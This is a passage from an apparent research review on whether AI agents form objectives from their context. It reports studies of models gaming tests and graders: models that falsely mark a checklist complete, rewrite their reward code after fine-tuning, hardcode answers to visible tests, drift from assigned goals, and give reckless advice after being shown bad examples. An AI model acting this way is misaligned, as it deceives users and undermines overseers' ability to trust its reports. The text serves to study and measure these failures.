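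The figure of 14 is weak evidence about the size of the reward's effect. True rewards beat having no memory in only 147 pairs. If rewards made no difference and ties were rare, true rewards would still come out on top in about a third of those, or 49 pairs. The much lower count suggests that many conditions tied, and the test counts ties as insensitive to reward.

In a further experiment, Kwon and colleagues showed Qwen-3.5-9B ten attempts at a programming problem and had it write 500 new programs. Without seeing the attempts, the model produced a program with the same structure as one of them 16.3% of the time. This rose to 34.3% when it saw the attempts without rewards, and was about 27% when all the rewards were set to zero. With the true rewards it was about 30%, and telling the model to try a meaningfully different direction barely changed that.

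They also tracked how often the model reproduced the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring attempts in particular:

| Context | Worst attempt | Best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| That attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True rewards, that attempt shown last | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| True rewards, short reasoning before the answer | 1.3% | 5.7% |

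As expected from reinforcement learning, true rewards make the model copy its best attempt more and its worst attempt less, and flipping the rewards reverses both changes. But an attempt's position in the list matters much more. Moving the best attempt to the end without changing its reward raised the rate at which the model copied it from 3.0% to 13.2% (14.9% in the paper's fuller results). The worst attempt gained little from the same move, so the model was not just copying whatever came last.

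Kwon and colleagues found that including the worst attempt in the context, without a reward, raised its log probability by 0.416 per token, which makes each token about 1.5 times as likely on average. Compared with giving no reward, giving one changed the log probability by at most 0.058 per token, or 14% of that increase. The difference between a true reward and a flipped one was 0.114, or 27%. The rates in the table also show a larger role for reward with the best attempt, where showing the attempt added 0.7 percentage points and its true reward added another 1.2. However, these rates are low, and some differ between the paper's main text and its appendix.

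The model seems to use relevant pieces of code from its earlier attempts, whether or not they form a working program. On one set of programming problems, the average score was 0.245 with the model's accumulated attempts in the context. Shuffling the lines of those attempts gave 0.243, and splicing different programs together gave 0.251, although most of the spliced programs would not run. Attempts at a different problem gave only 0.122.

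### Direction and size

Kaneko and Baldwin found a clear effect of reward and Kwon and colleagues found a weak one, largely because they measured different things. Kaneko and Baldwin used rank correlation, which measures only the direction of an effect. Suppose three attempts have scores of 10, 50 and 90, and showing them raises their log probabilities by 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42. The rank correlation is 1, even though nearly all of the increase comes from showing the attempts, whatever their scores. Kwon and colleagues measured the size of the effect, and also found that reward works in the expected direction.

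This doesn't resolve every disagreement. In the KAIST experiment, the worst attempt gained more probability than the best one even with true rewards, perhaps because the model was less likely to write the worst one to begin with. Song and colleagues found that performance dropped without rewards, and Kaneko and Baldwin found the same on DROP, but Kwon and colleagues found almost no change.

The type of task may explain some of this. A failed program contains useful code even if nobody scores it. But if a model has to sort messages into categories with arbitrary names, a past guess is of little use until a reward shows whether it was right. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) studied classification tasks of this kind. Removing or inverting the rewards eliminated nearly all the improvement. The models learned from their successes but learned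 poorly from their failures, which fits the KAIST finding that a low reward barely discourages repetition.

Model size also affects whether a model responds to rewards in its context. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models a ten-armed bandit and a history in which one arm appeared repeatedly. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, regardless of its rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. It responded to reward, mostly choosing the arm with the best rewards so far, but it explored poorly, leaving about a third of the arms untried when it played from the start.

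The KAIST results come from models at the smaller end of this range and from mid-range commercial ones such as GPT-5 mini. The replay experiments used only Qwen-3.5-9B. Most of the prompts asked only for code or a single action. A short piece of reasoning made the model much more selective, and it copied its best attempt more than four times as often as its worst, as the last row of the table shows. In ScienceWorld, flipped rewards also hurt performance more when the prompt expressed them in words such as "failure" and "partial success".

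Kwon and colleagues mainly studied raw records of attempts. When they replaced the records with the model's written reflections on what had gone wrong, its copying of earlier programs fell to about 12%, below the rate without memory. The next section covers experiments that also use reflection, but to study reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. Kwon and colleagues did not test models trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning, which can depend heavily on reward. Their results also do not show how a large model that reasons at length would use a score.

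### Picking up a behavior by repetition

A model that mostly repeats what it sees can acquire an unwanted behavior without optimizing anything. Suppose the coding agent from earlier happens to stop the timer early in a few of its first attempts. Those attempts stay in its context and make similar ones more likely, so it may keep stopping the timer early even if its score doesn't improve. In that case, the agent has picked up a habit from its context without acquiring the objective of raising its score.

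This copying makes some of the tests for a context-formed goal harder to interpret. An agent that continues after the user tells it to stop may seem determined, but it may only be repeating its earlier actions. In the KAIST experiment, an instruction to try something different barely reduced copying. A better test is to change the scores and keep the attempts the same, because an agent that seeks a high score should then change its behavior, while one that only copies should not. The transfer test described earlier still works, since copying can't produce a new method.

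An agent that saves its work can also carry habits from one context into later ones. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how a mistake in a stored record can affect a later task, and the record of that task is then stored too. When the researchers added errors to the initial memory of an agent called AgentDriver, its performance fell rapidly within 500 tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) adds that an error can enter the general lessons an agent draws from past attempts. The error can then affect later attempts and the lessons the agent draws from them.

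Repeating past attempts can still produce optimization if something other than the model selects which attempts it sees. Many agent systems keep successful attempts in memory and discard the rest. A model that imitates the remaining attempts will tend to score higher, even if it never sees a score. Kwon and colleagues found that memories of the highest-scoring attempts led to better programs than memories of the lowest-scoring ones. In such a system, the objective is in the rule a developer wrote for which attempts to keep.

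## Experiments in which a model takes up an unintended objective within a context

Researchers have used three designs to test whether a language model takes up an unintended objective while its weights stay fixed. One lets the model retry a task with its earlier scores in the context. Another gives an agent a long task and exposes it to a competing goal. The third fills the context with examples of bad advice. Each design has changed the behavior of some models, but the change is harder to interpret. A model that starts to misbehave may have acquired a new goal, found a new means to a goal it was given, or continued a pattern in its context.

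### A checklist that only cheating can complete

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested four OpenAI models on a task that cannot be completed honestly. In the scenario, an expensive machine learning experiment is already running, and the user asks the model to find a checklist of things that should have happened before it began. Most items are complete, but a few that the model was responsible for are not, and it is too late to do them. The model scores −1 if it reports this honestly and 1 if it edits the file so that the checklist looks complete.

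After a failed attempt, the model sees its score and a request to reflect on how it could do better. It then tries again in the same context, where it can read its earlier attempts and reflections. The run ends as soon as an attempt succeeds.

GPT-4o mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but with scores and reflection it did so in 2% of 512 runs. Extra attempts alone don't explain the increase, because the true single-attempt rate is probably below about 0.03%, so ten independent attempts would produce an edit in at most 0.3% of runs. The rates for the other three models (GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview) rose from just above 0% to as much as 97%, though the two o1 models had only 32 runs each. More capable models tended to edit the checklist more often and after fewer attempts.

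The copying that Kwon and colleagues measured can't explain the first edited checklist either, because the context contains no earlier edited checklist to copy. Something in the record of failures led the model to a new approach, whether the low scores, the written reflections or both. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because it compared single attempts only with runs that had both scores and reflections.

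The model seems to have found a new means to a goal it was given, rather than formed a new goal in context. The system prompt tells the model that it is being trained by reinforcement learning and describes the scores it can get, and the reflection prompt then asks it to improve. The model only had to discover that deceiving the user would raise its score. This is reward hacking, and a serious failure in a model trained to be honest.

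The design also makes gaming look more common than it would be elsewhere, because every honest attempt fails and a model that keeps looking for something better can only keep failing or cheat. McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also report that the models' written reasoning is often less coherently deceptive than in their clearest examples. Sometimes a model tries to finish the outstanding items, although the prompt says it is too late. A model that marks an item complete because it thinks it has just done the work has misunderstood its instructions, and may not be pursuing the score.

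Because each run stops at the first success, the experiment can't show whether the behavior persists. A longer version could continue after that success and give the model a similar checklist without a score. It could also reverse the scores in some runs, so that reporting honestly earned 1 and editing the file earned −1. A model with the objective of raising its score would then report honestly, while one that had acquired the objective of making checklists look complete would keep editing them.

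The checklist task was the fourth of five that other researchers had designed, each calling for worse behavior than the last. The model could score well by agreeing with the user's philosophical views in the first task, overrating bad poems in the second, and misreporting an easier version of the checklist in the third. Reflection led to gaming in all three of these too. In the fifth task, the user asks how many training episodes are complete. No file contains the answer, but the model can find the code that computes its own reward. To tamper with the reward, it has to rewrite that code and get past a test meant to detect changes.

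No model tampered with its reward through reflection alone. This happened only after McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on its own successful attempts at the earlier tasks. The fine-tuned model occasionally tampered with its reward in two of three training runs when they had collected those attempts with reflection, but never when they had collected them from single attempts. The worst behavior therefore required a change to the weights, although reflection had helped to find the examples that produced the change. If developers train a model on a transcript in which it discovered a trick, using that trick can become a lasting disposition.

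### Essays and their judge

Two papers from earlier in 2024, with different first authors named Pan, had described reward hacking within a context. Alexander Pan and others, in *Feedback loops with language models drive in-context reward hacking*, had a model repeatedly revise tweets to make them more engaging, and the tweets also became more toxic. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, describe that result as a side effect, since toxicity was separate from the engagement the model was trying to increase. They looked instead for a case where a score diverged from the quality it was supposed to measure.

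In one experiment, a copy of a model edited college application essays over five rounds while another copy judged them. The judge gave scores and written advice, and both copies had the same written criteria. People with a background in the humanities later rated the essays by those criteria without seeing the dialogue. With GPT-3.5, the judge rated the edited essays much higher than the human raters did. The human scores fell in the last round, while the judge's stayed high. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores were rising toward the end.

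The inflated scores seem to depend on the judge having read the earlier drafts and advice. The researchers also had a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay on its own, without the dialogue, and its scores were close to the human ones. If the author had learned to exploit GPT-3.5 with a certain kind of essay, the fresh copy should have given inflated scores too. A judge that has just recommended several changes may predict that the next draft will be better.

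The gap was also statistically significant only when the author and judge had the same number of past rounds in context. Pan and colleagues suggest that sharing a context leads the two copies to misread the criteria in the same way. Either explanation accounts for the gap without the author having an objective of its own. Its instructions were to improve the essay using the judge's feedback, and that feedback became less reliable as the dialogue went on.

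### Coding agents and visible tests

Coding agents are under similar pressure when they revise a program until it passes a set of automated tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied this with newer models and much longer tasks. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, which ranged from a small program for reading data files to a complete operating system kernel. The agents could see and run tests of individual features. The researchers held back a second set of tests that combined those features, as real use would, and defined the reward hacking gap as

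$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests that the program passes. An agent that passed 97% of the visible tests and 52% of the hidden ones would have a gap of 45 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Code had gaps of about 43 to 48 points.

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. The gaps tended to be larger for weaker models and longer programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. More rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

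However, a "reward hacking gap" is not necessarily evidence of reward hacking. An agent that did its best could produce the same gap by writing a badly designed program that handles each feature correctly but fails when the features interact. Poor design could also explain why weaker models did worse. The clearest sign of gaming is one case in which an agent asked to write a compiler (a program that translates code) produced 2,900 lines that looked up memorized answers to the visible tests. Even that agent was trying to pass tests that the researchers had given it as a target.

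In some runs, part of the optimization also took place outside the model. Two of the three search methods that Zhao and colleagues used keep the program with the best visible score or build on it. These methods can therefore select a program that games the tests even if the model wrote it by accident. Similarly, a memory that stores only successful attempts can raise scores without the model ever seeing the scores.

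*ImpossibleBench* (2025) separates gaming from poor work by using tasks that, like the checklist, can't be completed honestly, so a program can pass the tests only if the agent cheats. Frontier models frequently cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more. *SpecBench* found the opposite trend, perhaps because stronger models are better both at doing a task properly and at finding a way around it when they can't. The *ImpossibleBench* results show that models after GPT-4o will also cheat to reach a target, but the people who set the task still chose that target.

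### A long task with a rival goal

An agent working on a long task may lose the goal it was given and pursue another. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated investment fund. The agent manages a portfolio, and its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) gives it one goal, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Every quarter, it gets new money and a new list of stocks. No stock suits both goals, so the agent's purchases show which one it is pursuing.

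The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with a baseline run that had no pressure or change of goal. Let $\phi_e$ be the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks that fit its assigned goal, and $\phi_b$ the same share in the baseline run. Then

$$\text{drift through action} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

If the agent invests 80% of its money correctly in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, its drift is 0.2. Subtracting the test result from the baseline keeps ordinary incompetence from counting as drift. A second score measures drift through inaction, based on the stocks that the agent should have sold but kept. If such stocks make up 30% of its final portfolio in the test run and 5% in the baseline run, this score is 0.25.

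In the first experiment, the agent received emails and news articles that favored the other goal, though none directly told it to change. All four models drifted when the prompt merely stated the assigned goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when that goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal greatly reduced the drift.

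Reversing the two goals is a partial retargeting test, and it shows that the messages can push an agent toward either goal. But an agent that gives in to emails from unhappy investors may be trying to please the people it works for, which is closer to being suggestible than to acquiring a goal. The most effective messages appealed to the models' training to be helpful, harmless and honest, for instance by saying how a change of strategy would help pension funds.

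The unequal scores also suggest that the weights matter, because some models may have given up profit for the environment more readily than the reverse, though Arike and colleagues couldn't rule out that one set of messages was more persuasive. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents also drifted more readily in one direction than the other when their instructions conflicted with other values. It lists three likely factors: how well the instruction agrees with the model's values, the pressure on the agent, and the amount of accumulated context.

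### When a means becomes an end

The second experiment addressed a more specific worry, which Arike and colleagues call intrinsification. An agent may adopt a goal such as making money because it serves some other purpose, then go on pursuing it for its own sake. The agent's main goal in the experiment was to minimize emissions, but the prompt told it to maximize profits first, until the fund had $5 billion and could take part in large environmental investments. The agent had to check the fund's size itself and, once the fund reached the threshold, sell its high-emission stocks and buy cleaner ones.

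The first phase lasted up to 64 quarters (more than 90,000 tokens), and the researchers then observed the agent for ten more quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks across 240 runs, including those with hostile messages, and drifted only minimally through inaction. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell between these two. All four models drifted more after a longer first phase.

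An agent that had come to value profit for its own sake should keep its profitable stocks and also buy more of them. Without hostile messages, Claude 3.5 Haiku only kept them. In the second phase, it bought almost entirely the right stocks but often failed to sell the old ones, especially after a longer first phase. That looks more like failing to finish the task than adopting a new goal. GPT-4o mini is more likely to have adopted one, since it also kept buying the wrong stocks. When asked at the end of the hardest runs, it usually described its goal as something close to profit. But an agent that reads dozens of its own profit-seeking trades could easily give that answer, whatever had caused the trades.

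Arike and colleagues tested several explanations for the drift by altering the first phase. In one version, they replaced it with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so the distance from the original instructions can't be the main cause. In another version, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of random replies, and the models that drifted most in the original experiment also tended to drift most in this version.

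They take this as evidence that agents drift by matching the pattern of their own earlier behavior, but call it only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The test is also flawed because an agent that copies random strings can't use its trading tools, so it gets the maximum drift score without pursuing profit or anything else. The result shows that agents will imitate earlier replies at the expense of their instructions, but it doesn't show that this imitation makes them seek profit.

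A third version swapped the histories of the best and worst models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first phase than from its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had never bought the wrong stocks after its own first phase, sometimes did so after GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were not significant either, and a large gap between the models remained, so drift seems to depend on both the history and the model's weights.

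Even a clear case of drift here would not fully fit the definition of a context-formed goal, because the prompt included an instruction to maximize profits for a time. The agent might add only the decision to continue after that instruction expired. Ten quarters is also a short time to show that a goal persists.

### Taking over a drifting agent's work

Most newer models resist the pressure that Arike and colleagues applied. Menon and colleagues repeated the trading experiment with seven newer models or model versions, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. During 30 quarters of messages opposing a profit goal, none of them drifted beyond minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini drifted again. The prompt in these runs was even more explicit than the forceful one in the original experiment.

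The researchers then had the newer models take over partway through. They took the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from profit toward low emissions, put it in a new model's context as if it were the model's own past, and let the model manage the fund for ten more quarters. They measured drift in each quarter as

$$0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{A - M}{T}$$

where $A$ is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, $M$ is the money in stocks that don't, and $T$ is the total. With 70% in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones, drift is 0.3. Unlike the earlier score, this one can return to zero if the agent corrects its course.

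Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept drifting, though neither had drifted on its own. Models that reasoned before acting resisted drift better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when allowed to reason, usually identified the correct goal but often failed to carry it out fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Results varied a lot between runs of the same model. All the models also took over from the same record, and a different one might have affected them differently.

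This is good evidence that the context changed the behavior, since the weights and the system prompt stayed the same, but weaker evidence of a new goal. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini's record covered 32 quarters devoted to low emissions and then ten in which it should have switched to profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently brought its drift to zero within ten quarters of taking over. Most of the others identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old low-emission stocks.

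One transcript from a similar run, without a takeover, suggests why. Qwen3-235B identified two poor performers as obvious candidates for sale, then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. An agent that secretly valued low emissions would have no reason to put its new money into the most profitable stocks. Unclear instructions also caused some of the drift. When Menon and colleagues left out a sentence saying that the whole budget included existing investments, GPT-5 mini no longer followed the goal perfectly after a takeover.

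Their goal reversal test comes closer to showing an objective that persists without an instruction. A model first spent 15 quarters maximizing profit. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, as if it always had been, and let the same model continue for ten quarters. The system prompt no longer contained an instruction to pursue profit, so the model could get that aim only from its own record and from messages urging it to care more about returns.

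Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profit. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a strong ability to switch to low emissions, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did so immediately. Mixed strategies were very rare.

The available stocks changed from quarter to quarter, so the agents that carried on were doing more than repeating earlier trades. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that two stocks were no longer on offer and ranked the rest by expected growth. Applying a rule to new data in this way is a modest form of transfer. But "pick the stock with the highest growth" is an easy pattern to continue, and the messages in the second phase also favored profit. The evidence would be stronger if the agent found a different way to make money, such as hiding the emissions figures from the user, or kept seeking profit after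 someone pointed out the new prompt.

The effect of a takeover also depends heavily on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while reports of deaths and complaints pushed it to treat the sickest first. Drift in this case would arguably be an improvement. After taking over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue may be simpler than managing a portfolio, or that the models may have had their own preferences between the two values.

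None of these takeover runs included a plain correction after the new model had begun to drift, but a separate test suggests how models might respond to one. At the start of a new run, a user message told the agent to minimize emissions, although the system prompt said to maximize profit. Both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly obeyed the user, so they seem easy to redirect with a direct request. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini always kept to the system prompt. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift leveled off in long conversations and that simple reminders of the goal reduced it. If a reminder brings an agent back, the agent had probably lost track of its goal rather than replaced it with one it would defend.

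### A few examples of bad advice

The third design, which involves no long task, builds on emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers first found this by fine-tuning models, for instance on insecure code. In 2025, Afonin and others reported that examples in the context could have a similar effect with no change to the weights. They attributed it to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling a model to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

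In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight questions with reckless answers about either money or extreme sports, then asked it one of 64 other questions. Another model judged whether each answer was both coherent and misaligned. Across ten sets of examples, Gemini gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time after the financial examples and 32.3% after the sports examples. The rates were almost as high on 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health or crime. For example, Gemini advised a user who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family at home.

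Beyond four examples, adding more did little or nothing to strengthen the effect. With a single set of examples, the share of Gemini's coherent answers that were misaligned was:

| Number of examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 40.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 27.4% | 9.4% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| False beliefs | 3.3% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

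Gemini refused more often in the longer contexts, which may explain part of the decline in the first row. Liu and colleagues caution that the choice of examples or the length of the prompt could also be responsible. The strongest effect came from just two examples of risky financial advice, which is very little to learn from. It seems more likely that the examples prompted a reckless character the model could already play, much as two sample translations can be enough to get a model to translate into French. In a related test, describing a misaligned persona without giving any examples produced misaligned answers 68.8% of the time.

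Misalignment required both harmful examples and a reason for the model to treat them as behavior to continue. When the same reckless answers were presented as documents to consult, fewer than 1% of Gemini's answers were misaligned. In one test with the financial advice, adding an instruction to continue the documents' style and attitude raised the rate from 0% to 68%. The same kind of instruction had no effect when the documents contained sensible advice.

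The condition more relevant to agents presents the bad answers as the model's own earlier turns in the conversation. Without an instruction to continue in the same way, Gemini gave misaligned answers at most 4.8% of the time, and xAI's Grok 4.1 never did. With the instruction, the rates rose to about 50% in Gemini, and to 35% and 19% in Grok for the two kinds of advice. Gemini's rates were similar when the bad answers came from a tool, but Grok almost never continued those. In the takeover experiments, a bad record was often sufficient without an instruction, but an agent that takes over a portfolio is continuing the same task, whereas these models had to extend the bad behavior to unrelated questions.

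Many models didn't show the effect. In a smaller test, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers after examples of either financial advice or false beliefs. Several open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. The automatic judge missed some misaligned answers that human raters caught, so the rates for Gemini and Grok may be somewhat too low.

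The recklessness spread to new subjects, but not in a way that would reveal a goal. An agent with a goal finds different ways to bring about the same outcome, whereas Gemini's answers were similarly reckless but served no obvious common outcome. Financial and sports examples led to similar misbehavior on other subjects, which suggests that they selected one general disposition from the weights instead of each supplying its own aim. Gemini also answered each question in a separate context, so the experiment can't show whether the recklessness would last through an episode.

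Fine-tuning and prompting may not produce the same kind of misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models behaved worst on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance from that data and harmfulness was −0.73. This pattern was absent when they instead used a prompt to give a model an evil persona. However, they did not test narrow examples like those of Liu and colleagues.

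The reckless behavior was also easy to prevent. Liu and colleagues took prompts that told Gemini to continue the bad advice and added a system message saying to treat that advice as untrusted evidence. Without the message, between 40% and 56% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the subject and the wording of the attack. With it, there were no misaligned answers among 105 in any of the four conditions. Gemini received the message before its first answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model that has already begun to misbehave would resist correction.

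## How far the findings carry over to deployed agents

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose what the model would read, but deployed agents read whatever code, documents and replies they encounter in their work, sometimes for days at a time. Deployed agents also differ from the studied systems in other ways, some of which make a goal more likely to form in context and some less likely.

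### Studied systems and agents in use

A regression prompt contains only labeled pairs. An agent's context mixes the user's request with source code, error messages, documents by strangers and the agent's own notes. Much of this text describes aims, such as a request to fix a bug, a guideline that a project's contributors should publish their results, or a score printed by a testing tool. An agent therefore has far more material from which to pick up an aim that its user never stated, which makes a context-formed goal more likely. However, the user also tells the agent in plain words what they want, whereas a regression transformer gets no such instruction.

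The regression transformers' weights allowed them only to reduce squared error. Designers build a similar loss into the delta-rule layers of some released models, but those layers do the same fitting whatever the agent is working on, so its goals can't be inferred from them. An agent in use has no stated loss for its behavior as a whole. "Make this program faster" doesn't specify which inputs matter, how much memory the program may use or when to stop, so the agent has to decide these points from its context. This removes the main obstacle to the second premise, that the context determines what the model optimizes. It also weakens the first premise, because an agent without a stated loss may not steer consistently toward anything. The lack of a stated loss therefore makes it possible, but not necessarily likely, that an agent will form a goal from its context.

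Written reasoning is probably the most important difference between deployed agents and regression transformers. A regression transformer computes its answer in one forward pass, and the slope it has fitted is lost when the context ends. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning makes 10,000 forward passes, and each can build on the text produced by earlier ones. The agent can compare plans, write "get the score above 90" in a notes file, and read that line an hour later, or in another session if the software keeps the file. An aim can therefore guide the agent long after the event that prompted it, with no change to the weights. This makes it more likely that an agent will acquire a goal in context. But notes can preserve the user's instructions just as well, and people or monitoring software can read them.

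Most experiments on in-context reinforcement learning showed the model a reward after every attempt. Deployed agents rarely see one, and must judge how well they are doing from test results, error messages and users' replies. Without a visible reward, an agent has less chance to learn by trial and error how to game it, so the behavior in the checklist experiment should be less common. Coding agents are an exception, because they can often run tests as many times as they like. Hiding the reward also means that an agent must guess what counts as success, and it may guess wrong and competently pursue the wrong goal, a risk Leike illustrated with his bandit.

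The last difference is in training. Researchers trained the regression transformers and maze agents from scratch on one family of tasks. Developers train language models to predict the next token, then post-train them with methods that include examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. Part of post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and accept correction, and some evidence suggests that such traits carry over to situations outside training. This should make a model less likely to form a goal in context, and make such a goal easier to correct if it does form. But developers also use reinforcement learning to improve models on many kinds of automatically scored tasks, which may have the opposite effect.

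### What varied reinforcement learning selects for

In the maze experiments, the agent didn't know where the target was, so training favored weights that made it find out. Reinforcement learning on many different tasks has a similar structure. Each episode brings a new task and a grader, an automated process that scores the model's output. One grader might run hidden tests, another might compare a final number with the right answer, and a third might be a second model that judges the writing. The prompt often doesn't state the grader's rules. A model that infers from its context what the grader probably checks, and acts on that, can score well on all these tasks and on new ones. Training would therefore build into the weights a habit of inferring what earns a high score, and the model's specific objective would depend on the context.

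An AI could also do well without a habit of reasoning about reward, by learning a separate skill for each task. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to examine when training would favor each approach. It divides attempts into reward-seeking ones, in which the AI reasons about reward, and ones that rely on local skill. In the toy model, training increases the share of whichever kind earns more reward. The AI also gets better at each kind with practice, and improvement on one task partly transfers to similar tasks.

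On a single task, reward-seeking can outperform local skill either by earning more reward from the start, with local skill improving too slowly to catch up, or by starting level and improving faster. Adding tasks changes the balance because a general habit can improve with practice on all of them. If a training run of 10,000 updates is split evenly among ten unrelated tasks, each local skill gets 1,000 updates, but with a thousand tasks it gets only ten. A way of inferring what graders want could, if it transferred perfectly, benefit from all 10,000 in both cases. In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, more variety likewise leaves less specialized tuning for each task.

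In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking took over once training was varied enough, even when it was rare at first. The rarer it was at the start, the more variety this took. The result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do. The essay calls several of its other assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task locally doesn't help the AI when it reasons about reward.

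Readers raised objections that seem harder to answer by adjusting the model. One was that reasoning about reward takes extra computation. If the AI needs the local skill anyway to produce what the grader rewards, improving that skill directly may be more effective. Another was that arithmetic also works across many tasks, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. Varied tasks may therefore favor general strategies, but a further argument is needed to show that reward-seeking is one of the strategies they favor.

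Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., December 3, 2026) aims to replace such qualitative arguments with measurements. The paper, which has coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This supports the essay's main hypothesis, but the prediction gives only the direction of the pressure, not its strength in any particular agent's training.

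Another recent paper shows how one can measure this kind of selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For one training update, it can be written as

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]$$

$z$ is how strongly an output shows some trait, $\bar{z}$ is the average of $z$ over the model's outputs, and $w$ is the factor by which the update multiplies each output's probability. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes in the outputs' own trait scores. Suppose half of a model's outputs mention the grader, and an update makes those 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely. The covariance is 0.1, so the share that mention the grader rises from 50% to 60%.

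In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on math word problems for 20 steps and kept the trait scores fixed, so that selection was the only source of change. They tracked three internal features. At the start, one correlated positively with reward, one correlated negatively and one was neutral. A feature's initial correlation was associated with the direction of its change, but not with the size or course of that change. The equation also implies that a trait becomes more common if it accompanies reward, even if it doesn't cause it. A habit of thinking about graders could therefore spread through training even if it added nothing to the score.

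### Whether o3 came to follow its grader

Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because graders mostly reward what users want, so a model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt isn't reliable, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognize it as a test. When a prompt described a grader whose preferences conflicted with users', GPT-5.5 recognized the test and submitted the code that users preferred.

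The researchers fine-tuned models on invented news articles, memos and other documents, a method they call contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards list comprehensions and users prefer for-loops (two ways to build a list in the programming language Python), and another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If the first copy then writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models behave, so the models had no behavior to imitate. Each copy trained on two sets of roughly 4,600 documents each, one about the grader and one about users.

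The measure compares the rates of some behavior in the two copies, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Log odds are useful here because a rate close to 0 or 1 can't move much further. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please.

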